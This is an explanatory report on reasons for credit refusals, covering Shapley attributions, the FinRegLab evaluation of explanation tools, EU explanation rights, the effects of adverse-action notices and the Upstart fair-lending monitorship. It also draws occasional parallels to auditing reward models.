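The first bracket is the effect of switching factor 1 before factor 2, and the second is the effect of switching it afterwards. For K factors the formula becomes

share of factor k = Σ [s! (K − s − 1)! / K!] × [f(S and k switched) − f(S switched)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, and s is the number of factors in S. The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. The shares add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores. Ten factors can be switched in more than 3.6 million orders, but the model has to produce only 1,024 scores, because there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different mixtures of the two applicants. On a scorecard, where the factors don't interact, the procedure gives the same answer as subtracting points.

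Nair and colleagues tried it on a neural network trained on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers. Their rule refused anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeded 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted chance of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. A short credit history accounted for 59.5% of the 3.24 difference in log-odds, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 31.2%.

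Another applicant, at 85.8%, showed a weakness of the method. The model had three overlapping measures of overdue debt, with shares of 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6%, while credit history had 26.5%. A notice with four reasons would have listed overdue debt three times. The researchers therefore merged the correlated factors and recalculated, and overdue debt then accounted for 75.7% of the difference. Merging also avoids scoring implausible applicants, such as someone with four overdue accounts and nothing overdue, for whom the model may be unreliable.

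The lender also chooses how to merge rows. When the scorecard example compares B with A, the missed payment is the largest loss, at 119 points. If the lender merges the two rows about late payment, that loss falls to 95. If it also merges the two rows about how much credit B is using, the loss for card use rises to 119 and becomes the main reason, although B's record and score are the same.

### When two factors act only together

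Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which an applicant who relied on Shapley shares would miss the most useful correction. A short credit history and high use of credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but either one alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

The credit history is switched after the use of credit in half of all orders, where its step is 4, and before it in the other half, where its step is 0. Its share is the average of these steps, which is 2. The use of credit also has a share of 2.

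| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A lender that gives two reasons will cite late payments and inquiries. But paying down the cards would divide the applicant's odds of default by about 55, while clearing up the late payments would divide them by about 20 and removing the inquiries by about 12. If a credit bureau had reported the card balances wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check them.

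Ranking factors by the right-hand column would fix this case but fail in others. Suppose the model adds 4 if the history, the use of credit, or both are bad. An applicant with both problems gains nothing by correcting only one, so each would have an individual effect of zero and the notice would omit them, even though together they do the most damage. Their Shapley shares would still be 2 each.

The law does not specify which of these rankings a lender should use. The official interpretation accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two examples, but both examples assume that each factor has its own score. That was reasonable for the scorecards of 1985, when the text first appeared. Shapley shares usefully count a joint effect only once, but a notice does not report amounts, so there is no particular legal need for the shares to add up. Shanklin and colleagues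 conclude that a lender who ranks reasons this way still has to justify it.

They take a firmer view on the reference, although the law leaves that open too by accepting two different averages. They favour a reference close to the line for approval, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. The illustration by Nair and colleagues shows how much this matters. A 25% chance of default corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and the first refused applicant was at −0.88, only 0.22 over the line. The reference was 3.24 away. The Shapley shares therefore mostly explained the gap between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one. Nair and colleagues considered using the nearest approvable point, but noted that it differs for every applicant and that the line itself is only an estimate.

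Choosing a reference is less of a problem for a reward model than in credit scoring, since a score difference already compares two answers to the same prompt. Joint effects are as difficult to handle as they are in credit scoring. If a reward model favours a confident tone only in long answers, someone has to decide whether to report the tone, the length or both. Unlike a lender filling in a short notice, an auditor can report both columns of the table.

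### Hidden assumptions

Accurate reasons can still mislead someone who acts on them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares the reasons on US notices with counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more. Both disclose a few factors and withhold the rest, and the paper identifies four assumptions behind the belief that this helps people.

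One assumption is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who hears that their income is too low may take a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment and can lead to another refusal. Another assumption is that the lender's data can show which changes are comparable. An extra year in a job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, and neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant. Shapley shares avoid part of this problem by measuring every factor's contribution in log-odds, but the problem returns if the lender builds its reference from percentiles of its own data.

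Lenders also have to assume that the factors matter only for credit. But someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should not stay in the old one to improve a credit application. Finally, lenders have to assume that the model stays the same, responds to each factor in one direction only, and produces a simple yes or no. In practice, they retrain their models and set interest rates as well as approving loans. A model might also prefer people with two to four years in a job to those with five or more. If the notice then listed "length of employment", the applicant could not tell whether the period was too short or too long, and US law does not require the lender to say.

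Barocas and colleagues do not conclude that counterfactuals are better. A counterfactual points to whatever is easiest to change, so it can hide that a decision depended mostly on something the applicant cannot change, such as race. They worry more that lenders can choose what to disclose and use that freedom for their own benefit. A developer explaining its own reward model would have similar freedom. The assumption about the model's behaviour also matters for reward models, since one may favour longer answers up to a point and penalise them beyond it.

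### The European right to an explanation

EU law requires some of the explanation that US law lets lenders omit. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. According to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.

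On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to know about an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Giving them the algorithm would not be enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

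A US lender may give only "length of residence" as its reason. A company that followed the Court's suggestion would also explain whether another year at the same address would have changed the outcome. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, such a test would reveal the large effect of correcting the use of credit alone. It would miss the case where either of two problems is enough to trigger the penalty, unless the company tested changing both at once. The European right covers only automated decisions, and the person must ask for the explanation, whereas a US lender must send a notice unprompted, even when a loan officer made the decision.

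The Court also ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. Similarly, the developer of a private reward model could show it to an independent auditor without publishing it.

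## The FinRegLab test of tools that produce reasons for refusal

A lender that uses a machine-learning model usually gets its reasons for refusal from separate software that analyses the finished model. These reasons are hard to check because a model with hundreds of inputs has no list of true reasons to compare them with. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, partly solved this problem with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) wrote that they knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools based on lending rules. They also tested how well the tools helped find fairer models and manage model risk, and no tool did best on every task.

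### Models, applicants and tools

The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The researchers used half the records to build models and half to test them. The models predicted whether a person would fall seriously behind on any credit card, or go bankrupt, within two years of opening the new card.

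The researchers built two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on 44 features of the credit record. They also built two complex models on 652 features, a larger neural network and a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees. In pairs of one person who defaulted and one who did not, the boosted-tree model assigned the higher risk to the defaulter 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

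Under each model, applicants were refused if their predicted chance of default was above 10%. The researchers took a random sample of 3,000 people refused under the boosted-tree model and asked for the four features that best explained each refusal, since a notice usually gives up to four reasons. Seven companies, including Zest AI, Fiddler and H2O.ai, joined the project, and five of them supplied reasons. The researchers added four open-source versions of their own, making nine sets of answers.

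Six of the nine tools used SHAP, a software package that approximates the Shapley values described in the previous section. Four of these ranked features by signed Shapley value, so they picked the features that had raised the applicant's predicted risk most. The other two ranked features by absolute value, ignoring whether a feature had raised or lowered the risk, so they could give a long credit history as a reason for refusal even when it had helped the applicant.

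The remaining three used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores for records similar to the applicant's and treats the features with the largest weights as the most important.

### Two tests that need no true reasons

For the nearest-neighbour test, the researchers matched each refused applicant with the other applicant most similar on the four features the tool had named. Suppose a tool attributes a refusal to two late payments, 90% card use, a one-year-old account and five inquiries. If the model approves most other people with that combination, something else must have caused the refusal. When a tool names the right features, the nearest neighbour should therefore rarely be someone the model approved.

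In the perturbation test, the researchers took the applicant's record, improved the four features the tool had named, and ran the model again. They moved each numerical feature by one standard deviation in the favourable direction, without going beyond the range in the data. If the tool had picked the right features, the predicted chance of default should fall further than it would after the same changes to either four random features or the four features most closely correlated with the named ones.

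Neither test requires knowing the true reasons for a refusal, because anyone with access to the model can run it on any record and see its output. But the results are only relative, so they can show that one tool's features matter more than another's, or more than random ones, but not that a tool has found the four most important.

### How accurate the reasons were

The table gives averages for each group of tools. Lower figures are better in the two columns on neighbours, and higher figures are better in the two columns on changed features.

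| How the four features were chosen | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Approved after changes, complex models | Approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Shapley values | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On the complex models, all four raw Shapley tools did well, with 3% to 6% of neighbours approved. LIME was only slightly better than choosing features at random. The tools that ranked Shapley values by absolute size had up to 24% of neighbours approved, so a small choice in sorting the output made a large difference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME, though in a test for unfairness on synthetic data.

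Improving the features that the best tool identified won approval for only 15% of applicants scored by the complex models. Improving the raw Shapley features lowered the predicted chance of default by about four percentage points on average, which is enough to get someone at 13% approved but not someone at 30%. Four features out of 652 have little effect on their own. The highest approval rates for other models were 32% for the logistic regression and 38% for one of the models that the companies built themselves.

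The two tests give such different impressions because features in a credit record are correlated. Someone with the same number of 60-day late payments as the applicant probably has similar numbers of 30-day and 90-day ones. The neighbour test therefore captures the influence of the four named features and of any others correlated with them, while the perturbation test changes only those four. A tool could even pass the neighbour test by naming a feature that the model ignores, if that feature is closely correlated with one that the model uses. The comparison with correlated features guards against this. The raw Shapley features had more effect than their closest correlates in every comparison, and the LIME features did in 56% of them.

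For the logistic regression, the tests rank the tools in opposite orders. Raw Shapley values did better on the neighbour test and LIME did better on the perturbation test, perhaps because LIME's linear formula suits a logistic regression. Shanklin and colleagues prove that several standard measures of faithfulness can disagree in this way, and argue that the measures test different claims about the model.

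Suppose a model refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. A notice that gives only the bankruptcy passes the neighbour test, because the model also refuses everyone else with a bankruptcy. It fails the perturbation test, because the applicant would still be refused for the default if the bankruptcy were removed. If the model refuses only people who have both, the same notice gets the opposite results. Whoever runs the tests has to decide whether a notice should give reasons that are enough to explain the refusal or reasons whose removal would change it.

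### Paths to approval

The researchers also asked the companies for a set of changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. US law does not require this. The researchers told the companies which features a person could change in that time and how far those features typically moved.

| Model | Average number of changes suggested | Applicants approved after the changes |
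|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

The averages for the complex models combine very different results from individual tools. For the boosted-tree model, one tool suggested 235 changes per applicant, and these changes led to approval for 98% of applicants. The published averages imply that the other three tools suggested an average of about four changes per applicant and succeeded for roughly 15% of applicants, about the same as the best result in the perturbation test. For the large neural network, the most successful tool suggested 538 changes per applicant and succeeded for 73%.

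These are changes to features, and one action can change many at once. Paying off a card, for example, alters the balance, the share of credit in use and several averages. But many of the suggestions were still unrealistic. On average, a quarter of those for the boosted-tree model and 43% for the large neural network exceeded the largest change in the data.

The suggested changes also had little in common with the reasons for refusal. For the complex models, a company's list of reasons and its list of changes for the same applicant typically shared one feature, and for more than a third of applicants the lists shared none. So a lender that accurately reports why it refused someone usually hasn't told them how to get approved.

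Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, came to a similar conclusion from three public credit datasets. They counted a feature as responsive if the applicant could get approved by changing it alone. With a boosted-tree model, 82% of refused applicants in FICO's home-equity credit data had no responsive feature among the four that SHAP chose. The figure was 99% in a German dataset and 43% in the third. LIME's figures for the same datasets were 93%, 100% and 42%.

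Some of these applicants had no way to get approved, including 53% of those refused in the FICO data. But in the German data, 68% could have been approved with a single change, and the SHAP lists almost never included it. Cheon and colleagues also found a model that would approve one applicant, whose monthly income was 4,100, only if that income fell by at least 581.

Their results support FinRegLab's on usefulness, but they did not test whether the reasons were accurate. Age, for example, may be the true reason for a refusal even though nobody can lower it.

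### When the lender chooses the tool

FinRegLab also compared the four features that different tools named for the same applicant. On the complex models, two raw Shapley tools had an average of 1.8 features in common, and two LIME tools had 0.3. On the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 and 1.1.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, had argued that this kind of disagreement defeats the legal purpose of an explanation. The bank explains its own refusal of a loan, and its interests oppose those of an applicant who may contest that refusal. If several respectable methods give different reasons, the bank can pick the method whose reasons are hardest to challenge, without lying or manipulating anything. Bordt and colleagues add that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so an outsider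 cannot prove that the bank picked the wrong one.

They identify other choices that give the bank the same power. It can adjust a method's settings or change the reference. Changing the reference was enough to change the reasons in the earlier scorecard example. The bank can also choose between models. On a medical dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases but could still produce different explanations for a case on which they agreed.

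FinRegLab's data show the same effect in lending. The boosted-tree model and the large neural network were about equally accurate, yet only 30% of the reasons a raw Shapley tool produced for the same applicants matched across the two models. Both sets of reasons may be accurate, since the models may rely on different features. In that case, a bank could choose which reasons to give applicants by choosing which model to use.

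The main reply is that much of the disagreement is about detail. One tool may name 60-day late payments and another 90-day ones, but both would appear on a notice as "delinquency". FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) therefore calls grouping related features particularly important when a lender uses machine learning. Blattner and Spiess report that grouping, or allowing for correlations, resolves most of the disagreement among the accurate tools.

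Their figures support this reply only moderately. When they sorted the features into 14 categories by type of information, the overlap between raw Shapley tools on the complex models rose from 1.8 to 2.25 out of four. It reached 3.1 only when they used four categories based on type of loan, such as "mortgage" or "credit card". With so few categories, even bad tools often agree, and the overlap between LIME tools rose from 0.3 to 2.4. A notice that gave "credit card" as a reason would also tell the applicant very little.

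The correlations are better evidence for the reply. When two raw Shapley tools listed different features, those features were often closely related. The average correlation between features in the same position on their lists was 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs and 0.13 for the LIME tools.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out a drawback of grouping. If "revolving credit" has a large share, the lender still can't tell whether to write that the balance was too high, the limit was too low or too much of the limit was in use. The lender also chooses the groups, as in the scorecard example.

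FinRegLab's tests narrow the choice of explanations, although Bordt and colleagues are right that tests cannot settle which of two good ones is correct. A lender that used LIME on a complex model, or ranked Shapley values by absolute size, would have trouble defending its reasons against these results. A regulator could narrow the choice further by making lenders commit to the tool, the reference and the groups before they decide any applications. A lender could still pick the combination that suited it best overall, but it could not change the method to suit a particular applicant.

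Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. This is sound advice if the examiner already knows what to look for, such as different treatment of men and women. Explanations are more useful for finding faults that nobody has thought of. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations help with debugging, where everyone involved wants to find the fault.

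### What the study left out

FinRegLab tested only the features behind a notice. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features from the companies, so the companies could not translate their results into the wording that consumers see. A lender with accurate features could still send a vague or misleading notice.

The researchers built their models with standard software and did much less testing and revision than a lender would, so the exact percentages may not carry over to models in use. They also drew the refused applicants from the whole range of risk, including many far from approval, which lowers the success rates of the suggested changes. They did not test how the choice of reference affects the reasons and left that for later research. The results do not name the companies, so a lender cannot use them to choose a product.

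### Using the design for other scores

The design needs only a model the tester can run repeatedly and a set of cases, so it would also work for a reward model. Suppose a tool reports that answer A beat answer B mainly because A was longer and used bullet points. For the neighbour test, the auditor would collect other pairs of answers that differ in the same two ways and count how often the reward model scores the longer, bulleted one higher. For the perturbation test, the auditor would shorten A, remove its bullet points and measure how much of its lead over B disappears.

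The comparison with correlated features would be especially important. Longer answers tend to contain more detail, so the neighbour test alone could not show whether length or detail raises the reward model's score. The auditor would also need to cut detail while keeping the length the same, and compare the effects. Comparing with random features is too weak a test, because changing four of them hardly affected the average prediction in FinRegLab's complex models.

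An auditor of a reward model can have new answers written for any comparison, an advantage over FinRegLab, which had to find its neighbours among real applicants. The main difficulty is that an answer, unlike a credit record, has no fixed list of features. Someone has to decide what counts as a feature, and a tool given only length, tone and formatting cannot show that the reward model was responding to something else.

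## What the notices have changed for applicants and lenders

FinRegLab's tests showed that some tools can find accurate reasons for a refusal, but those reasons are useful only if they change something. Congress hoped that giving reasons would reduce discrimination, leave applicants better informed and reduce mistakes in credit records. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), FinRegLab's policy analysis accompanying the tests, notes that nobody has defined these goals well and that they can conflict. A very specific reason, such as a 90-day late payment on a mortgage, helps an applicant spot a false record, but broader wording may be more useful to someone who next applies to a different lender with a different model.

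The duty to give reasons may also have changed how people build credit models, because they know that every refusal will need an explanation, though this was not among the duty's stated aims.

### Deterring discrimination

Testing whether the notices deter discrimination would require comparing how lenders treat equally creditworthy applicants from different groups with and without the duty to send notices. US history doesn't allow a clean comparison, because the 1976 amendments that created the duty also widened the ban on discrimination. The ban had covered only sex and marital status, and the amendments added race, religion, national origin and age. If lending became fairer afterwards, the wider ban may have been the cause.

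Defenders of the notices can fairly reply that the notices may deter lenders in ways no regulator or researcher would see. For example, a lender might drop a rule against applicants from a certain district because it does not want to print that reason. But a lender has little to fear if nobody can tell whether the printed reason is true. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and give an innocuous reason instead.

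Regulators have other ways to look for discrimination. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of lenders that used advanced scoring models. At credit-card lenders, examiners compared application outcomes statistically and found that Black and Hispanic applicants fared disproportionately worse than white applicants in both approvals and pricing. Some of the scoring models contributed to the gaps. A single notice could not have revealed this, because it describes only one applicant. The CFPB did not name the lenders or say how many there were.

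These lenders already had to explain their refusals, so the duty evidently does not prevent disparities. It may still be a deterrent, since a disparity can arise without anyone intending it, and the gaps might have been larger without the notices. The examiners' findings show the limits of reading explanations one at a time. An auditor of a reward model would likewise need to compare scores across many answers to find a pattern that no single explanation reveals.

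### Teaching applicants

Barocas and colleagues quote a passage in which supporters of the duty expected a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit". A researcher could test this by randomly assigning refused applicants to more or less detailed notices, then checking whether they understood the reasons, applied again and got approved. The law requires lenders to give every refused applicant an explanation or an offer of one, but lets them say more than the minimum. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published.

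The closest evidence comes from an experiment on credit scores. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) studied 406,994 customers of the student-loan company Sallie Mae, which began showing borrowers their FICO scores on its website in June 2015. All of them could log in to see their scores, but Sallie Mae randomly chose about 90% to receive quarterly emails saying that a new score was available. The emails contained no personal information, and the remaining customers received none.

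In the first year, 12.3% of borrowers who were not sent emails looked at their score. The emails raised that share by about 8 percentage points and also affected borrowers' credit records.

| Outcome after one year | Effect of receiving the emails | Estimated effect of viewing the score page |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account at least 30 days late | −0.7 percentage points | −9.0 percentage points |
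| FICO score | +0.7 points | +8.2 points |
| Had a score above 620 | +0.4 percentage points | +5.1 percentage points |

The middle column is the direct result of the experiment. The last column assumes that the emails affected only the extra 8.1% of borrowers they brought to the page. Those borrowers would then account for the whole gain, and two-thirds of a point divided by 0.081 is about 8.2 points each. For comparison, removing a bankruptcy from someone's record raises their score by 10 to 15 points. In the control group, 17.5% of borrowers had a late account at the end of the year, so a fall of 9 percentage points would roughly halve that rate.

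The assumption would be wrong if an email from a lender simply reminded people to pay their bills. A separate group of 37,393 borrowers stopped receiving emails after three quarters. A year later, their credit records did not differ significantly from those of borrowers who still received the emails. This is evidence against an effect of repeated reminders, but the first few emails could still have worked as reminders.

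The fall in late payments was largest after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, although the gain in scores lasted. The fall was concentrated among borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638, whose rate of late payment fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points for everyone else. The researchers had no data on income or savings, so they could not rule out that some people improved their scores in ways that hurt the rest of their finances.

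The experiment tested the effect of showing people their score, not of giving them reasons for a refusal. The participants were existing borrowers with an average age of 25, and more than half were still studying. Everyone who opened the score page saw the score together with two reasons for it, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the score from that of the reasons. About 30% of borrowers had been assigned only reasons they could not act on, such as how long they had held their accounts. Late payments fell significantly even among these borrowers, so the reasons probably do not fully explain the drop.

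A survey supports this, although fewer than 1% of the borrowers answered it. Respondents in the email group were 7.1 percentage points more likely to know roughly what their score was, and fewer of them overestimated it. They were no better at telling which habits help or harm a credit record, but for all but one habit, more than 90% of the control group already knew the answer. People who know that late payments are harmful may learn more from seeing a low score than from a notice that cites "delinquency". If so, the most instructive part of a US notice may be the credit score, which the FCRA requires lenders to disclose if they relied on it.

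Some consumers know less than these borrowers did. In a 2005 survey by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, many did not know that using all their available credit could lower their scores. Such consumers could learn from a clear notice. FinRegLab reports that some lenders write more clearly than the law requires, for example by writing "too many credit card payments more than 30 days late" instead of a stock phrase about delinquent obligations.

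*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports that critics have argued applicants can rarely act on the notices. Cheon and colleagues gave this argument strong support when they found that the listed reasons often included nothing an applicant could change to get approved. One proposed remedy is to supplement or replace the reasons with advice about how to qualify.

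FinRegLab warns that someone who is told they were refused because of the balance and late payments on their mortgage might concentrate on paying it down, fall behind on other loans and still be refused. At a 2021 CFPB event, some participants explored online tools that would let applicants try combinations of changes, and FinRegLab recommends testing such designs on consumers. The critics have shown that accurate reasons often make poor advice, but refused applicants may still learn something from them.

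### Correcting errors

Error correction is easier to measure, because credit bureaus and lenders keep records of disputes and decisions. A refused applicant can get a free copy of their current credit report, which may differ from the one the lender saw, and dispute any errors in it. *Consumer Credit* (Hillman, 2003), a GAO statement to the Senate, describes a 1992 study of such applicants that the credit bureaus' trade association commissioned from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

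| Stage | People | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refused credit | 15,703 | 100% |
| Requested their credit report | 1,223 | 8% |
| Disputed something in it | 304 | 2% |
| Had the refusal reversed by the time of the study | 36 | 0.2% |

The credit industry takes figures like these as evidence that serious errors are rare. But 92% of the applicants never requested their report, so the study cannot show how many of them were refused because of a mistake. Of those who disputed something, about 12% got the decision reversed. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have found the error without a notice. It is more than thirty years old, but it is still one of the few studies to have followed refused applicants.

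Since then, other ways of seeing a credit report have become much more common. By industry figures that Hillman could not verify, the bureaus were giving consumers about 16 million reports a year, 84% of them after a refusal or similar decision. In *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System*, the CFPB (2012) estimated that as many as 44 million people a year obtained their reports in 2010 and 2011. Only about 1 million of them got their reports directly from the bureaus after a notice of refusal or worse terms. Most used a credit-monitoring service or the free report that everyone can request once a year. The first figures are for reports and the second are for people, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

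Consumers who spot an error may not get it fixed. The GAO's survey found that most consumers did not fully understand their dispute rights, including that filing a dispute is free. The CFPB (2023) reported that it frequently encountered people who had tried to correct a mistake and got a different outcome from each of the three national bureaus, or found that the wrong information had changed.

Some refused applicants get errors in their credit reports corrected and then get the loan. Arthur Andersen's figures cannot show how much the listed reasons contributed to this, because the notice also tells applicants they can get a free report. Someone who had never had a student loan would notice an error if the listed reason were "student loan default", but probably nobody would notice one from "length of credit history".

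### Lenders that had not checked their reasons

The notices can't do much good if the reasons are wrong. In the examinations it described in January 2025, the CFPB also looked at how auto lenders produced their reasons, in some cases from models with more than a thousand input variables. The lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices, including how they selected the reasons, complied with the law, and they had never validated that their selection methods gave accurate results.

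The CFPB reported that the lenders had not established whether the reasons were true, but it did not report that they were false. Examiners directed the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders then revised their procedures and submitted reports on the validation, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its findings.

Lenders also make more ordinary mistakes. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2025), a legal blog, examiners recommended that lenders with faulty notices test updates to the software that produces the notices, have underwriters record their reasons for each refusal, and have a second person review every notice before it goes out.

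The auto lenders had always had a duty to give accurate reasons for refusing loans, but they began validating their methods only after examiners told them to. Pressure from regulators has since weakened, although the duty remains in force as of December 2026. The CFPB has withdrawn guidance, and the law firm Hudson Cook (2026) reports that a number of enforcement cases were dismissed after the change of administration in early 2025.

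### Whether the duty leads to simpler models

A lender that has to name its reasons may avoid using data it would be embarrassed to name. According to FinRegLab, this requirement can strongly influence whether lenders use new kinds of data, such as records of how an applicant interacts with the lender online. Lenders consider how the public, regulators and competitors would react if a notice revealed that they used such data.

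The duty also gives builders a reason to use monotonic constraints, which allow the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. A notice that names a factor but not its direction is easier to understand if the model constrains that factor in this way.

The notices have not forced lenders to give up complex models. In 2023 FinRegLab reported that machine-learning models were deciding hundreds of thousands of credit applications every week. Most lenders that had adopted these models probably used separate explanation tools, even if the model was meant to be interpretable. The notices may also constrain lenders less as models become more complex, because a lender that compresses 1,500 inputs into a few phrases has more room to hide an awkward one than a lender with 15.

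The January 2025 findings also count against the idea that the duty makes builders selective. Some auto lenders kept any variable that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring how much it helped or recording why they needed it. They also lacked an adequate process for checking, before adding a variable, whether it might act as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic.

The main argument against the duty to explain is that it may keep lenders from using better models. About 20% of US adults, and almost 30% of Black and Hispanic adults, have too little credit history for the most widely used scores. More accurate models that use new data could help lenders assess some of them. *Five policy uses* quotes an earlier CFPB remark that uncertainty about the rules "may be slowing" the adoption of AI in lending. But clearer rules could reduce that uncertainty without removing the duty.

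To measure the loss in accuracy, a researcher would have to train models with and without constraints on the same data and find out how many lenders chose constrained models because of the notices. FinRegLab called for more research on the trade-off between constraining a model and explaining an unconstrained one afterwards. In its own tests, the boosted-tree model was more accurate than the logistic regression, but that difference doesn't measure the accuracy lost because of the notices. The logistic regression had far fewer features, and the best tools could give fairly accurate reasons for the boosted-tree model's decisions, so a lender would not have had to choose the simpler model.

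A duty to explain reward models could be easier to evaluate than the credit-notice rules, because the developer who reads the explanation can also change the model. An auditor could ask for a record of every change made because of an explanation, such as adding training pairs to stop the model from rewarding length. Lenders have never had to keep such a record, so nobody can count the variables they have left out of their models since 1976 to avoid naming them on a notice.

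## The Upstart monitorship and the search for fairer credit models

The CFPB's examiners found gaps between racial groups by comparing outcomes across many applicants, but regulators seldom publish such tests in detail. Much more is public about the testing of Upstart, a company that scores borrowers for banks. An outside law firm tested its model from 2021 to 2024 and reported the results.

Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through its platform in 2021, according to the CFPB. Upstart's machine-learning model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early, because both affect what the lender earns. The platform converts these predictions into an interest rate and refuses the applicant if the rate is above every eligible bank's maximum. The model uses ordinary credit records and facts about education, such as what graduates of the applicant's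 college typically earn.

### What the parties agreed

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded in a report on lenders that use such data that applicants who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but it stopped grouping colleges by their students' entrance-test scores. It also adjusted graduates' incomes so that the colleges it classed as minority-serving counted the same, on average, as other colleges. Nobody measured the effect of these changes, because the later tests covered only the revised model.

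The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then negotiated the *Auditing Agreement* with Upstart, dated 1 December 2020. It appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor for two years from the firm's first periodic report. Upstart paid the monitor's fees, which were capped at a total of $1.75 million and could not depend on the findings. In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart over discrimination during the term.

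Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (April 2021), the first of four reports under that title, set out the background. Relman Colfax published its test methods in November 2021, a possible alternative model in September 2022 and its final conclusions in March 2024.

Relman Colfax, working with the machine-learning company Sentrana and the statistician Bernard Siskin, built a replica of Upstart's core model, experimented on it, and planned to retrain promising versions inside Upstart's system. Upstart could withhold source code and details of its algorithm unless the monitor judged them reasonably necessary for the tests. In the early proxy tests, the team worked with generic labels instead of the inputs' real names. Relman Colfax later wrote that the safeguards for confidential data made the work much slower than a company's internal testing.

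The monitor had the final say over what its reports contained, except that it could not publish Upstart's results on specific tests. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but the parties agreed not to go to court to enforce the contract. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the two groups could end the agreement and were again free to sue over discrimination. The monitor therefore had much of the independence that bank regulators wanted from validators, but little power to make Upstart change its model.

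### The adverse impact ratio

The monitor's main measure was the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 340 of 1,000 Black applicants. The ratio is 34% / 50% = 0.68. At the white approval rate, the lender would have approved 500 Black applicants, so the shortfall is 160 people. If a different model approved 440 Black applicants and still approved 500 white applicants, the ratio would rise to 0.88 and the shortfall would fall to 60.

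Relman Colfax looked for alternative models if a group's ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. This is stricter than the 0.80 rule of thumb in US employment law. The monitor argued that a stricter threshold made sense because an automated model is easier to rebuild and retest than a hiring procedure. The threshold also prevents tiny changes from blocking large improvements. If the model that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 also lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98, the monitor could still recommend it.

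Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't record race, so Upstart estimated it from surnames and addresses. A person with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted half toward each group.

The ratio does not adjust for differences in credit history, so a low ratio does not prove discrimination, as the monitor stressed, because one group may have more applicants who would default. But comparing only applicants with equal credit scores would assume that the scores were justified, and a different score might predict default just as well with a smaller gap between groups.

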